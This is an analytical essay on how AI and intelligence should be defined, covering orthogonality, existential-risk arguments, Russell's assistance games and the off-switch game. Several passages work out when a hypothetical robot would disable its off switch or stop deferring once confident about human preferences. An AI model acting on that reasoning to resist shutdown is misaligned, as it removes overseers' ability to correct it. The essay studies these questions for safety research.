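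The French psychologist Alfred Binet designed his 1905 test to find children who needed special education. American psychologists who supported eugenics turned it into a way to rank people. During the First World War, they tested 1.75 million people for the US Army. One of them, Carl Brigham, used the results in a 1923 book that ranked races by intelligence and contributed to stricter immigration laws. Brigham later admitted that the analysis was baseless.

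Cave suggests that this history still affects debates about AI. People who associate intelligence with the right to rule may find it natural to fear that intelligent machines will enslave them, and those who already hold power because of their supposed intelligence would have the most to lose. He also suggests that associating intelligence with the professions draws attention to lawyers who might lose their jobs and away from poorer people, whom AI is more likely to harm.

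The history is good evidence that people have treated intelligence as a measure of human worth. The effects on the AI debate are more speculative, and Cave presents some of them as hypotheses. Perhaps the best supported is the effect on the technology industry, for which he cites research showing that academic fields that prize "brilliance", including computer science, have fewer women and African Americans. His explanation for the fear of superintelligence is harder to test. Even if it is right, a fear with a discreditable origin can still be justified, so the machines' abilities and goals would need separate study.

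Cave takes no position on the science of general intelligence and doesn't want to abandon the word. His history is mainly a warning about normative definitions. If people tend to hear "intelligent" as "fit to be in charge", they may trust a machine too much because it meets a capability-based definition of AI. A definition that called only safe machines AI would make the label even more flattering, and nobody could stop companies from putting it on machines that didn't meet the definition.

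### Social choices in accounts of AGI

Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) argue in *Unsocial Intelligence* that every account of AGI depends on contestable judgments about what is valuable. One reason is that intelligence is a thick concept, meaning it both describes and evaluates, so those who define it must decide which behaviour counts as good. The other is that AGI is a technology people propose to build, and whether something is worth building is a political and ethical question.

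Blili-Hamelin and colleagues compare accounts along several dimensions. One is economic value, which OpenAI's charter makes central. Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar go further and propose testing whether a machine can turn $100,000 into $1 million within several months. Another dimension is physical ability. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed that a machine should be able to enter an average American home and make coffee, whereas Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" leaves out physical tasks. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues find this omission puzzling because physical tasks seem no harder to measure than mental ones.

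Accounts also differ on whether a machine must think in a human-like way, whether it must be good at everything, and whether to compare it with one person or with groups. Bostrom includes humanity's combined intellectual capability in the comparison. The choice of tasks matters too. In 2023, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig wrote that language models had already achieved the most important parts of AGI. Models then were poor at arithmetic and at sticking to facts, so this judgment implied that those abilities were less important. Gary Marcus, by contrast, regarded logical and arithmetical reasoning as necessary.

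Some definitions look neutral because their authors want only a common vocabulary. "Levels of AGI" began as one of these, intended for comparing models, assessing risks and measuring progress. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues doubt that one vocabulary would be best for all three, since designing one to assess risks requires first deciding which risks matter most. Concern for safety also influenced the paper's definition, although the definition doesn't require safety. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues point out that the paper rejects Suleyman and Bhaskar's money-making test partly because the test might create alignment risks, meaning roughly that a machine might pursue the wrong goals.

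The argument convincingly shows that people's values influence which definition they choose, but not that "AGI" means something good or that the definition should include a desirable property. Wozniak's test, for example, reflects a view about which tasks matter, but a machine could pass it by making excellent coffee and still harm the people in the house.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues do not recommend adding safety or controllability to the definition. Their recommendations mostly concern who should choose it:

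- Researchers should study intelligence in its social setting, as well as in isolated individuals doing standard tests.
- Because a definition of AGI could have large social effects, social and political values should openly influence whether people accept it.
- The people whom AI will affect should have a real say, for example through elected representatives or citizens' assemblies.
- The resulting decisions should remain open to dissent, and they could include a decision not to pursue AGI at all.

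They don't think transparency would be enough. They compare the definition of AGI with reports on climate change. Lay readers of those reports often lack the expertise to work out what would follow from different value choices, even if the authors disclose the choices they made. They also don't want a referendum on every technical question. Wider participation would make the choice of a definition more legitimate, but it wouldn't determine the answer. A citizens' assembly might well decide that a capability-based definition, with strict rules for whatever meets it, serves the public best.

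A footnote in the paper suggests that definitions should not settle open empirical questions, such as whether a machine needs human-like processes to get human-like results. By the same reasoning, a definition of AI should not settle whether people will be able to control highly capable machines.

### The orthogonality thesis

If "intelligent" implies only competence, a very intelligent machine might have terrible goals. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, formulated this idea as the orthogonality thesis, which holds that nearly any level of intelligence can be combined with nearly any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. For example, a superintelligence could want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

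Bostrom allows for some exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory for complicated goals, and an intelligent agent that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is also only about what is possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that people who have shown only that hostile AI is possible go on to write as if it were likely. The objection is fair, because how likely a goal is depends on how engineers build and train the machine.

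Bostrom's orthogonality thesis depends on defining intelligence as instrumental rationality, or "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". He avoids the word "rationality" alone because some philosophers give it a more normative meaning. Derek Parfit, for example, imagined a man who cares about his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday, and considered this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that but observes that the man could still be a brilliant planner. Similarly, even if there are moral facts that would motivate anyone who fully understood them, a machine could be excellent at planning and lack the faculty needed to understand them.

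If intelligence included good goals, the orthogonality thesis would be false by definition, because no machine with terrible goals would count as intelligent. But a machine whose goal is to count grains of sand would still plan just as well as before. Bostrom defends the instrumental notion of intelligence as the most relevant one for predicting what a system would do.

### The two-notions objection

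A common argument that AI poses an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction, has two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is the orthogonality thesis, which implies that such a machine could have almost any goal, so it might have one that leads to our extinction. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object that the premises use "intelligence" in different senses. The first concerns general intelligence, which is like human intelligence but greater. The second concerns instrumental intelligence, the ability to find ways of reaching a given goal.

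Müller and Cannon argue that using one meaning of "intelligence" in both premises doesn't help. If both concern general intelligence, orthogonality becomes doubtful, because people can revise their goals for ethical reasons and a machine with greater general intelligence should be able to do so too. If both concern instrumental intelligence, the premise about control becomes doubtful. A program that is superb at Go represents nothing beyond the board. To threaten anyone, it would have to reason about the world outside the game and realise, for example, that it cannot win if someone turns it off. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that can realise this could not also realise that some things matter more than winning at Go.

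In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) replies that both premises need only instrumental intelligence. Working out that it cannot win while switched off helps a machine win. The machine could also reflect on its final goal, but it would need a standard to judge it by. A machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible might consider whether to care about ecosystems instead. It would judge that change by the number of paperclips, so it should usually keep its goal.

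There are exceptions. For example, if a more powerful machine threatened to destroy every paperclip unless the first machine changed its goal, and offered a huge number of paperclips if it did, changing its goal would be the better way to get paperclips.

The Go program could likewise consider the statement that killing all humans has negative utility. Häggström argues that if "utility" means Go victories, the statement is false, and the program's intelligence would help it see that. If "utility" means pleasure minus suffering, the program might agree that the statement is true and still not care.

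This reply would fail if three contested claims in moral philosophy were all true: that there is an objective morality, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover it, and that any such agent that discovers it will act on it. Häggström doubts that all three are true but doesn't rule it out. He admits that his reasoning is slightly circular, because the paperclip example assumes that a superintelligence could keep a goal like making paperclips. He concludes that the possibility that all three claims are true lowers the risk but doesn't remove it.

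Häggström has the stronger argument on the central point. The risk argument requires only that a machine beyond human control *could* keep a harmful goal. Reflection would defeat that argument only if it reliably led such machines to better goals. People sometimes revise their goals for ethical reasons, so reflection can improve goals, but people also reflect at length and go on doing harm. Müller and Cannon are right, though, that an argument about superintelligence should state which abilities it assumes. They also accept orthogonality for instrumental intelligence and grant that highly capable instrumental AI could cause very significant damage, so neither side thinks that skill in reaching goals makes a machine safe.

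### Wisdom

One response is to build more into the concept of intelligence. The psychologist Robert Sternberg has proposed "adaptive intelligence", which ties intelligence to the common good. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues suggest that intelligence could include the ability to determine which goals are worth pursuing. Other researchers keep the usual meaning of "intelligence" and propose that machines should also be wise.

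The ability to judge goals is different from the habit of acting on those judgments. A fraudster may understand what would be good for a victim and use that understanding to steal. A capability-based definition could therefore include the ability to judge goals as one more skill, although testers would have to agree on which goals are worthwhile.

Requiring a machine to *serve* the common good before we call it intelligent would redefine the word, because "intelligent but wicked" isn't a contradiction in ordinary English. A redefinition can be worthwhile if it brings some gain, but English already has a suitable word in "wise", since "wise but wicked" does sound close to a contradiction. Psychologists who study intelligence also distinguish it from wisdom. Cave quotes one of them, Ian Deary, who writes that intelligence tests "do not measure creativity or wisdom". Keeping the two words separate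 lets us describe the machine that most worries people, one with a great deal of intelligence and no wisdom.

Wisdom might be a better target for engineers than intelligence alone, but it would not ensure controllability. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues contrast completely subservient machines with ones that could question the goals people give them and perhaps resist. The second kind might be wiser, but it would also be harder to direct or stop.

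Perfect moral conduct would not guarantee human safety either. Häggström recalls a case from Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence* in which the true morality requires maximizing pleasure. A machine that acted on it would convert all the matter it could into whatever arrangement produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Human brains are not that arrangement, so the machine would kill us all and would be right to do so under that morality.

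## Russell's proposal to define AI by human objectives

Stuart Russell does not ask anyone to build good goals into the word "intelligent". He accepts that intelligence is skill in achieving goals, but thinks AI researchers were wrong to make that skill their whole aim. Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible*, contrasts two claims, which in slightly different words are:

- Machines are *intelligent* insofar as we can expect their actions to achieve *their* objectives.
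- Machines are *beneficial* insofar as we can expect their actions to achieve *our* objectives.

Researchers have tried to build machines that are intelligent in this sense, but Russell thinks they should probably have been trying to build beneficial ones all along.

On Russell's account, a machine has objectives only because people give it some. "Their objectives" are therefore whatever somebody wrote into the machine, while "our objectives" are what people actually want. Russell uses the term "standard model" for the practice of building machines that optimise an objective people fix in advance. Other fields also follow this model. Control engineers minimise a cost function, statisticians minimise an expected loss, and economists design policies to maximise welfare or profit.

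His main example of the gap between the two kinds of objective is the software that chooses what people see on social media. Its designers typically tell it to maximise clicks. It can do this by showing people what they like, or by changing the people, because users with more extreme political views click more predictably. An algorithm that learns to change people in this way achieves its objective very well. *Human Compatible* blames such algorithms for, among other things, a resurgence of fascism. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* is more careful and says only that the effect may be contributing to polarisation and extremism.

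Neither claim defines AI, since the one about our objectives defines "beneficial". But Russell also writes in the same paper that "a more sensible definition of AI would have machines pursuing our objectives".

### How Russell's view changed

Russell worked for more than twenty years with the definition he later criticised. In the early 1990s, AI textbooks treated search, game playing and language as separate topics, and he wanted a theme to unite them. He found it in the rational agent, a system that chooses actions likely to achieve its objectives. In the resulting textbook, *Artificial Intelligence*, Russell and Norvig (1995) tied rationality to the success an agent can expect given what it has perceived. If a door falls off an airliner onto someone crossing the street, the decision to cross was still rational, because nobody could have foreseen the accident.

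The same chapter contains an early example of a badly chosen objective. If we judge a cleaning agent by how much dirt it picks up, a clever one will bring in a load of dirt every morning and clean it up again. In 1995, Russell and Norvig proposed fixing this by measuring how clean the floor is instead, but they did not suggest that the agent should doubt the measure.

Russell had already revised the aim of AI once, for a different reason. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian (1995) objected that no real system can be perfectly rational, and proposed bounded optimality instead. A machine with finite speed and memory can run only a finite number of programs, and the aim is to find one that does at least as well as any other in the environments the machine has to deal with. In *Defining Intelligence*, Russell (2017) still called intelligence "the ability to act successfully"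 and thought this was in some sense the right definition, though he was already worried about very competent machines with badly chosen objectives. He cited King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and a 1960 warning from the mathematician Norbert Wiener that we had better be sure of the purposes we put into machines.

By 2019, Russell thought the definition itself was flawed. The problem with perfect rationality had been that nobody could achieve it, but *Human Compatible* warns that people might "succeed too well" at building machines that optimise fixed objectives.

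The textbook changed less than the book for general readers. According to the publisher, the definition of AI systems in the fourth edition of Russell and Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence* (2020) now allows for an agent that "may be uncertain" about the true objectives of the people it works for. That wording implies that the agent works for somebody, which is an idea about its purpose. But it permits uncertainty without requiring it, so an agent that is certain of a bad objective still seems to count as an AI system. Russell and Norvig also kept their section on rationality, titled "Good Behavior", and gave unknown preferences about four of the book's more than a thousand pages.

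### The argument for a new definition

Russell's argument in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Researchers took a definition of intelligence that suits humans and applied it to machines.
2. It suits humans because they are entitled to pursue their own objectives, and machines are not.
3. People can seldom specify their objectives completely and correctly.
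4. The field should therefore define AI as machines that pursue our objectives.

The historical premise is roughly right. Legg and Hutter, for example, condensed definitions of human intelligence into one sentence and applied it to any agent. However, Russell mentions that some early researchers were more interested in imitating human thought, and that engineers and economists also use the standard model. AI may have inherited the model from those fields as much as from a theory of the human mind. This matters little to the argument, because a definition borrowed from the wrong place could still be useful.

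The premise about entitlement is the weakest. Russell asks whose objectives we would pursue if not our own, but nobody has to be entitled to an objective to pursue it intelligently. A burglar who plans a perfect break-in is intelligent but has no right to what he steals. The same difficulty arises with Russell's own example, the bacterium *E. coli*. It swims for longer when it senses that glucose is becoming more concentrated and tumbles more when the concentration falls, which is likely to get it more glucose. Russell calls it "no intellectual giant" but thinks it has a little intelligence. It would be odd to ask whether a bacterium is entitled to glucose, so entitlement cannot be what makes the definition reasonable.

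Russell doesn't need this premise. In *If We Succeed* (2022), he makes nearly the same argument but appeals to prudence instead of entitlement. He argues that it is not rational for people to deploy machines with fixed objectives when those objectives may well differ from their own. This premise is better because it doesn't depend on what machines deserve, so someone who thought that a machine could have rights might still accept it.

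The claim that people cannot fully specify their objectives has the most support. Russell notes that in stories about three wishes, the last wish is always to undo the other two. He allows exceptions for chess and other artificial problems, whose rules define exactly what counts as winning. Medicine is more typical, because a system that recommends treatments affects patients, relatives, doctors, insurers, hospitals and taxpayers, and nobody knows all of their preferences at the start.

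An incomplete objective isn't always dangerous, though. A navigation program that minimises driving time may ignore the driver's preference for the coast road, but this only makes the drive less enjoyable. Russell explains in Science Focus' *How to make AI that works, for us* that people can reset a stupid machine and try again, but may not be able to do so with one more capable than its designers. The premise therefore supports caution about powerful machines much more than a new definition for all of AI, since most AI can be switched off and repaired.

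Even if all three premises are true, they only show what we should build, not how we should define AI. To reach his conclusion, Russell also needs the premise that researchers tend to build whatever their field's definition describes. *Human Compatible* gives some reason to believe this when it describes a field that has always assumed that more intelligence is better. But researchers might have assumed this under any definition, because more capable machines are worth more money.

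### Assistance games

Russell's alternative to the standard model has three principles. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible, it is initially uncertain what those preferences are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. Assistance games are a mathematical formulation of these principles.

The simplest assistance game has one human and one robot. Both receive the same payoff, which depends on what the human wants. Only the human knows what that is. The robot starts with a probability for each thing the human might want and revises these probabilities as it watches the human act.

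Suppose a kitchen robot assigns equal probability to its owner wanting tea and wanting coffee. It estimates that people who want tea take out the teapot nine times in ten, and that people who want coffee take it out one time in ten. The owner takes out the teapot. By Bayes' rule, the probability of tea rises from 0.5 to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05) = 0.9, and the robot puts the kettle on. If the owner knows the robot is watching, she may take the teapot out early to signal that she wants tea. Assistance games allow for such signals, unlike the older method of inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers what people want from behaviour that its presence doesn't affect.

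Uncertainty about the objective matters only if the robot can learn more about it. If the robot could never find out what its owner wanted, it could just as well choose the action with the highest average value, as in the standard model. Russell therefore sees the main difference between the two models as the information about preferences that people give the machine while it is running.

Such a game is usually too hard to solve in practice, because the robot has to plan for everything it might come to believe. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, found a class of games that a robot can solve exactly. In these games, several opening moves may serve the human's task equally well, but one of them reveals the goal. A human who wants to be understood picks that move, and a robot that expects this learns the goal in a single step. A robot that assumes the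 human is only trying to complete the task can't tell the goals apart. The paper demonstrates the method on a simple block-building problem. Russell reported in 2024 that an assistance-game program was working in the video game Minecraft, where it figures out what a player is building and helps.

### The off-switch case

The best-known result about assistance games concerns whether a robot will let people switch it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, including Russell, 2016) describes a robot with three choices. It can act without letting the human intervene, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide. The robot aims to maximise value for the human, but it doesn't know how valuable the action is.

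Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and -10 with probability 0.4. Its choices then have these values:

| Robot's choice | Action is good (0.6) | Action is bad (0.4) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | -10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to a human who never errs | +10 | 0 | 6 |
| Defer to a human who errs with probability *e* | 10(1 - *e*) | -10*e* | 6 - 10*e* |

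Deferring to a human who never errs is worth 6, because the human allows the action when it is good and prevents it when it is bad. The robot has no reason to avoid being switched off, since the human does this only when the action would do harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved more generally that if the human is rational, deferring is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out to be good or bad.

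If the human gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, deferring is worth 6 - 10*e*, which is better than acting at once only if *e* is below 0.4. If the human pressed the switch at random, *e* would be 0.5 and deferring would be worth only 1, so the robot would do better to disable the switch and act. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, where it would be irresponsible to show the toddler an off switch.

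The limit of 0.4 is also the robot's own chance of being wrong if it acts. More generally, if the robot thinks the action has a probability *p* of being good, and *p* is at least a half, deferring is better than acting only when *e* is less than 1 - *p*. So the robot defers as long as it thinks the human is less likely to make a mistake than it is.

The result also depends on the stakes. If the bad outcome were -100 instead of -10, acting at once would be worth -34, and deferring would be worth 6 - 46*e*. A robot that put the human's error rate above about 13% would then switch itself off rather than act or ask. This assumes that people err as often when the stakes are high as when they are low. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead assume that people make a mistake less often the more serious it is.

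*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) models the human as sending signals that the robot uses to estimate preferences. It confirms that a robot will never disable the switch if the human is fully rational. If the human's rationality is limited, the robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain. Even then, uncertainty may not be enough. In the example with *e* above 0.4, the robot is quite uncertain but still disables the switch.

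The robot's objective stays the same in all of these cases, because it pursues human objectives both when it defers and when it overrides the toddler. Defining AI as machines that pursue our objectives therefore defines it by *benefit*, or intended benefit. Such a machine is controllable only if it is uncertain enough about what people want and confident enough in their judgment. Someone who wanted the definition to guarantee an off switch would have to add that as a separate requirement.

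### "Making AI safe"

In *AI: What If We Succeed?*, a talk to AI safety researchers, Russell (2024) asked them to change how they speak. He called "making AI safe" a "conceptual trap" because it suggests that AI systems simply arrive and safety researchers must then deal with them, as if an alien spaceship had landed and somebody had been told to make its contents safe for humanity. He said researchers should instead ask how to make safe AI, meaning systems that are safe by construction. He wanted the whole field of AI to do this, not only the part called AI safety, and said it should become more like aviation and nuclear power.

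Russell illustrated the point with an invented history of flight, in which the industry gives up on machines and breeds birds large enough to carry passengers. In tests, the birds eat the passengers or drop them in the ocean. When the regulator asks for proof of safety, the breeders lobby Congress to remove the regulations, succeed, and go ahead. Russell thinks AI companies have likewise chosen the wrong technology, one that nobody can make confident statements about, and then resist any rule that would require such statements. He recommended assistance games and two other approaches. Engineers could build AI from components they understand, or they could restrict a system to choosing the next valid step in a mathematical proof, so that it can only draw true consequences from what people tell it.

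The talk overstates how far design alone can guarantee safety. Russell said that if researchers do their job properly, they won't have to do any testing, but the aircraft makers he holds up as a model test their designs a great deal. A proof that a machine is safe depends on assumptions about the world, and somebody has to check them. In the off-switch example, the proof that the robot will defer assumes that people rarely make mistakes. If the true error rate is higher and the robot knows it, the robot disables the switch. That rate can't be derived mathematically.

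Russell's advice to design for safety from the start doesn't depend on this claim or on a new definition. An engineer can follow it while using "AI" for both safe and unsafe systems. Later in the talk, Russell conceded that "safe" is too general to define and asked for specific red lines instead. He also complained that during work on the European AI Act there were several attempts to define general-purpose AI systems as not AI at all, which would have left them unregulated. A normative definition could have the same effect by accident if lawmakers adopted it, because the law would not cover machines that failed to pursue human objectives.

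### A good design or a class of machines?

Russell's proposal seems to describe how to build AI well rather than define which machines are AI. *Human Compatible* is open to this objection because it promises "a better definition of what counts as a good AI system". If some AI systems are good, others are presumably bad but still AI.

The claim about beneficial machines would also be awkward as a definition of a class, because "to the extent that" describes a scale, and somebody would have to decide how beneficial a machine must be to count. *Pursuing* our objectives is also different from achieving them. A household robot whose only aim is to help, but which breaks most of the plates, is pursuing its owner's objectives without achieving many of them. It would be AI if the definition required the right aim, but perhaps not if it required good results. The definition by aim resembles the one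 based on function, under which a machine that does harm can be a malfunctioning AI.

A machine could also start or stop qualifying as AI without itself changing. Suppose a family owns a robot with a fixed program for tidying the house exactly as they like it. If they sold it to neighbours who hate having their papers moved, the robot would no longer be pursuing the objectives of the people around it, although its program and abilities would be the same.

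Russell has a good answer to some of this because he means to redefine the field. *If We Succeed* ends by asking for "a change in the definition of AI itself", from a field concerned with optimising given objectives to one concerned with machines that are provably beneficial to humans. He calls the old notion of intelligence unary, because it concerns the machine alone, and the new one binary, because it concerns the machine and the people it serves. A field can aim to benefit the people it serves, as medicine aims at the health of its patients.

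Read in this way, the proposal escapes the objection, but it also gives up any claim about which machines are AI.

The proposal also excludes less than it seems to. Russell treats the standard model as a special case of the new one that applies when people can write down everything that matters. A chess program whose objective is to win would therefore qualify as AI. The social-media algorithm is harder to classify, because it served the company's objective of earning money from clicks but worked against its users' interests.

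### When the machine has learned enough

A robot that defers to people because it is uncertain what they want may stop deferring once it finds out. Eliezer Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that studies risks from advanced AI, calls this the problem of fully updated deference.

The off-switch example shows how a robot can stop deferring as it becomes more certain. When the robot gives the action a 60% chance of being good, it defers if its owner errs less than 40% of the time. If it watches its owner for a year and becomes 99% sure, acting at once is worth 9.8 and deferring is worth 9.9 - 10*e*, where *e* is the owner's error rate, so it defers only if the owner errs less than 1% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that in the limiting case, a robot that is certain what the human wants will defer only to a perfectly rational human.

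One reply is that a helpful machine ought to behave this way. If the robot knows what its owner wants, and she is about to press the switch by mistake, stopping her serves her objectives. We don't fault the self-driving car for ignoring the toddler. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add that even a robot that knows a person's preferences perfectly has reason to listen to her, because she may know a fact about the world that it lacks, such as that the bridge ahead has collapsed. Russell also stresses that people's preferences change over time, and a robot that took this into account would never entirely finish learning them.

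These replies work only if the robot has learned the right thing. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes a hypothetical AI that is supposed to optimise human preferences and plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. It is unsure of the colour and would gladly ask, but it has no doubt that people want paperclips. Its uncertainty doesn't help anyone, because what people actually want isn't among the possibilities it considers.

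Russell allows for this problem in his summary of the theory. The guarantee that a robot in an assistance game will not make people worse off holds only under assumptions about the robot's initial beliefs, including which preferences it considers possible. The objection is therefore more a warning about how much depends on those beliefs than a refutation of the mathematics. It is more damaging to the proposed definition. A machine with mistaken initial beliefs would still be trying to pursue our objectives as it understood them, so it would meet a definition based on a machine's aim, even as it grew more confident and harder to correct.

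### Whose objectives?

"Our objectives" are the objectives of eight billion people who want different things. Russell is often asked whose values he plans to put into the machine, and he answers that he would put in nobody's. In *Human-Compatible AI*, Gardels quotes him as saying that putting in values is the mistake to avoid. Russell would instead have machines learn to predict which life each individual would prefer. This would take billions of models, but he notes that Facebook already keeps more than two billion individual profiles.

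Predicting what people want doesn't settle what to do when they disagree. As a simple possibility, Russell suggests a machine that maximises the sum of everyone's utility, where a person's utility is a number for how much they want something. The machine would follow American preferences when an action affected only Americans, and Chinese preferences when it affected only Chinese people. An action that affects both groups requires trade-offs, and Russell points out that this is true whether an AI system, the United Nations or God makes the choice.

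Russell's story about a household robot shows why the rule for trading off people's objectives matters. Harriet comes home hungry and asks her robot Robbie for dinner. Robbie replies that people in Somalia need help more urgently, tells her to cook for herself and leaves. Robbie is doing what an AI should if "our" objectives are the sum of everyone's, but has failed if they are the owner's. Russell acknowledges other problems with adding up utilities. Someone might exaggerate their needs to get a larger share, and some people take pleasure in the suffering of others, which a machine would have to either count or ignore.

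*The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that assistance games assume each person has a utility function, and leave the machine uncertain only about which one. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin argued that some values have no common measure. If he was right, a person torn between a career and caring for a parent may have no utility function that settles the choice for a machine to find, however long it studies them. The paper also objects that assistance games treat facts about how people behave as instructions for how a machine ought to behave.

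*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) addresses part of this problem by extending assistance games to people who cannot rank all of their options, so the framework does not have to assume a single complete ordering. Russell also denies that behaviour reveals preferences directly. A person who loses at chess did not want to lose, so a machine needs to understand human limitations before it can work out what someone was trying to do. He admits that little is known about how people decide. He mentions Daniel Kahneman's argument that the self who lives through an experience and the self who remembers it can disagree about how good it was, and it isn't obvious which of them a machine should serve.

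Russell's answer is a persuasive reply to critics who think he wants to impose his own values. It also supports his claim that disagreement is not a defect peculiar to machines, because governments face the same trade-offs. It gives less support to his definition, because people can disagree about whether Robbie should have gone to Somalia and still want to agree that Robbie is an AI. If the definition depended on the answer, they would have to settle a question in moral philosophy first.

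### Machines that imitate people

Russell developed his argument about machines that optimise fixed objectives, but most people now associate AI with large language models. In the 2024 talk, he said that these systems do not optimise a fixed objective in the way the standard model describes, because their makers train them to imitate human behaviour. He thought this made matters worse, because people act on goals, and a system that learns to imitate them may well acquire those goals and pursue them for itself instead of helping people to achieve theirs. He mentioned chatbots that had tried to persuade people to marry them, which is a normal goal for a person but a "perfectly deviant" one for a machine.

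If he is right, these systems have copied some of our objectives, which is different from pursuing them in the sense the definition requires. A robot pursues its owner's objective if it helps her drink coffee, but has only copied it if it wants to drink coffee itself. Language models would then not be AI under the proposed definition, although nearly everyone calls them AI and Chen and colleagues consider the best of them generally intelligent.

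Russell offered fairly weak evidence in the talk that imitation produces goals of this kind. He relied on Occam's razor, arguing that the simplest way to reproduce the behaviour of something with goals is probably to have goals. But a system could also propose marriage because the conversation resembled a love story, without having any goal beyond producing the next sentence. Since the first language models, developers have also added training that rewards models for answers that people rate highly, which brings in some evidence of human preferences, and for completing tasks correctly, which brings back the fixed objectives of the standard model. It is difficult to say whether models trained in all these ways pursue our objectives, their own or none.

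Russell could accept the consequence and say that the field has built the wrong thing. He might remove language models from AI, as biologists removed whales from the fish in spite of common usage. But biologists could tell a whale from a fish by examining it, and nobody can yet examine a language model and reliably determine whose objectives it is pursuing, so nobody would know which of the field's most important systems counted as AI.

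## Whether an unsafe machine is still AI

Russell often defends his proposal by comparing AI with older kinds of engineering, especially bridge building. In Ford's interview *Stuart J. Russell*, a chapter of the book *Architects of Intelligence* (2018), he compared unsafe or uncontrollable AI to a bridge that collapses. The bridge is a poor one, and the AI "is just not good AI". He added that not being supposed to fall down is "built into the meaning of the word 'bridge'", and that AI needs a definition under which it stays under human control. These remarks could support three different claims:

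- Membership: an unsafe machine is not AI.
- Quality: an unsafe machine is AI, but it is bad AI.
- Duty: a competent AI researcher works on safety.

Only the membership claim requires a normative definition.

Russell moves between quality, duty and membership within a few sentences. His phrase "not good AI" is about quality. His remark that civil engineers don't boast that their bridges stay up while a rival's collapse is about duty. His request for a new definition sounds like a claim about membership, but he then calls control and correction "necessary characteristics of good AI", which is about quality again.

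### Bridges that fall down

The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State opened in July 1940 and collapsed that November in a wind of about 40 miles per hour. Engineers who study the collapse still call the structure a bridge. The wreckage was perhaps no longer a bridge, but only because it no longer spanned anything. The structure was plainly a bridge when it was most dangerous, while it was standing and people were driving over it.

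Russell could agree with all of this, because he said only that a bridge is not *supposed* to fall down, and things often fail to do what they are supposed to do. If he is right, part of the meaning of "bridge" concerns how a bridge ought to be. It doesn't follow that a bridge that falls was never a bridge, because a function can set a standard for a kind of thing without determining which things belong to that kind.

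In a 2018 essay, the computer scientist Michael Jordan compared current AI to bridge building before civil engineering existed, when some bridges fell. Engineers later learned much more about loads and materials, and their profession came to expect safe designs, but the older structures were still bridges. This precedent supports giving AI researchers a duty to work on safety, and it suggests that they could take on that duty without changing what counts as AI.

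In his talks, Russell mostly uses the comparison to make this point about duty. In *Provably Beneficial AI*, Russell (2017) asked whether the field could change how it defines itself, and noted that a civil engineer says "I design bridges" without adding that they stay up. A slide from Russell (2019) reads "It isn't 'AI safety,' it's AI". Both remarks concern how researchers describe their work. In another talk, Russell proposed "Not just AI" but provably beneficial AI, which implies that plain AI might not be beneficial.

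Russell has also distinguished the field from its products. On a podcast from Aventine, he recalled a dinner in 1994 at which a guest from Wall Street said that AI had failed in the 1980s. Russell considered this a category error, like saying that physics had failed, because a field isn't a piece of technology that can break, as a toaster can. By the same reasoning, a field can neglect safety but cannot fall down, so the comparison with a fallen bridge must apply to individual machines. An unsafe machine can still be AI, just as a broken toaster is still a toaster.

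The comparison is also weak because a bridge that collapses has failed at its job of carrying people across, while the machines that worry Russell would be extremely good at theirs. A closer parallel would be a bridge that carries traffic perfectly but that nobody can close in a storm. It would be dangerous, and the authorities should probably never have opened it, but it would still carry people across. To call it a bad bridge, we need a wider standard than whether it does its job. Russell does argue for a wider standard in AI, that machines should serve our objectives, but the bridge comparison doesn't supply that argument.

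### Fusion and containment

Russell made a similar comparison with nuclear fusion in "Of Myths and Moonshine", a 2014 comment in the discussion of Lanier's *The Myth Of AI* (2014) on the website Edge. Lanier had argued that fear of an AI takeover distracts people from more practical dangers. If someone learned to print cheap killer drones, he wrote, it would hardly matter whether an algorithm or a group of teenagers was sending them out. Russell's title refers to the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed atomic power as "moonshine" in 1933, one day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

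Russell asked the field to change its goal from pure intelligence to intelligence "provably aligned with human values", in a passage reproduced on the website of the Future of Humanity Institute, then a research group at Oxford. He called this problem "an intrinsic part of AI", much as containment is part of fusion research. He was comparing fields of research, so the passage supports the claim about duty. His later slides support it too. In them he asked whether fusion researchers are Luddites if they point out the need for containment, to make the point that people who work on a technology's dangers need not be its enemies.

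Controlling AI differs from containment in a fusion reactor, though, because a machine could go on working very well after people had lost control of it. In the most common reactor design, magnetic fields hold a very hot gas away from the walls. If the fields fail, the gas touches the walls and cools, and the reaction stops. A researcher who ignored containment would therefore mainly get a reactor that didn't work, rather than a dangerous one.

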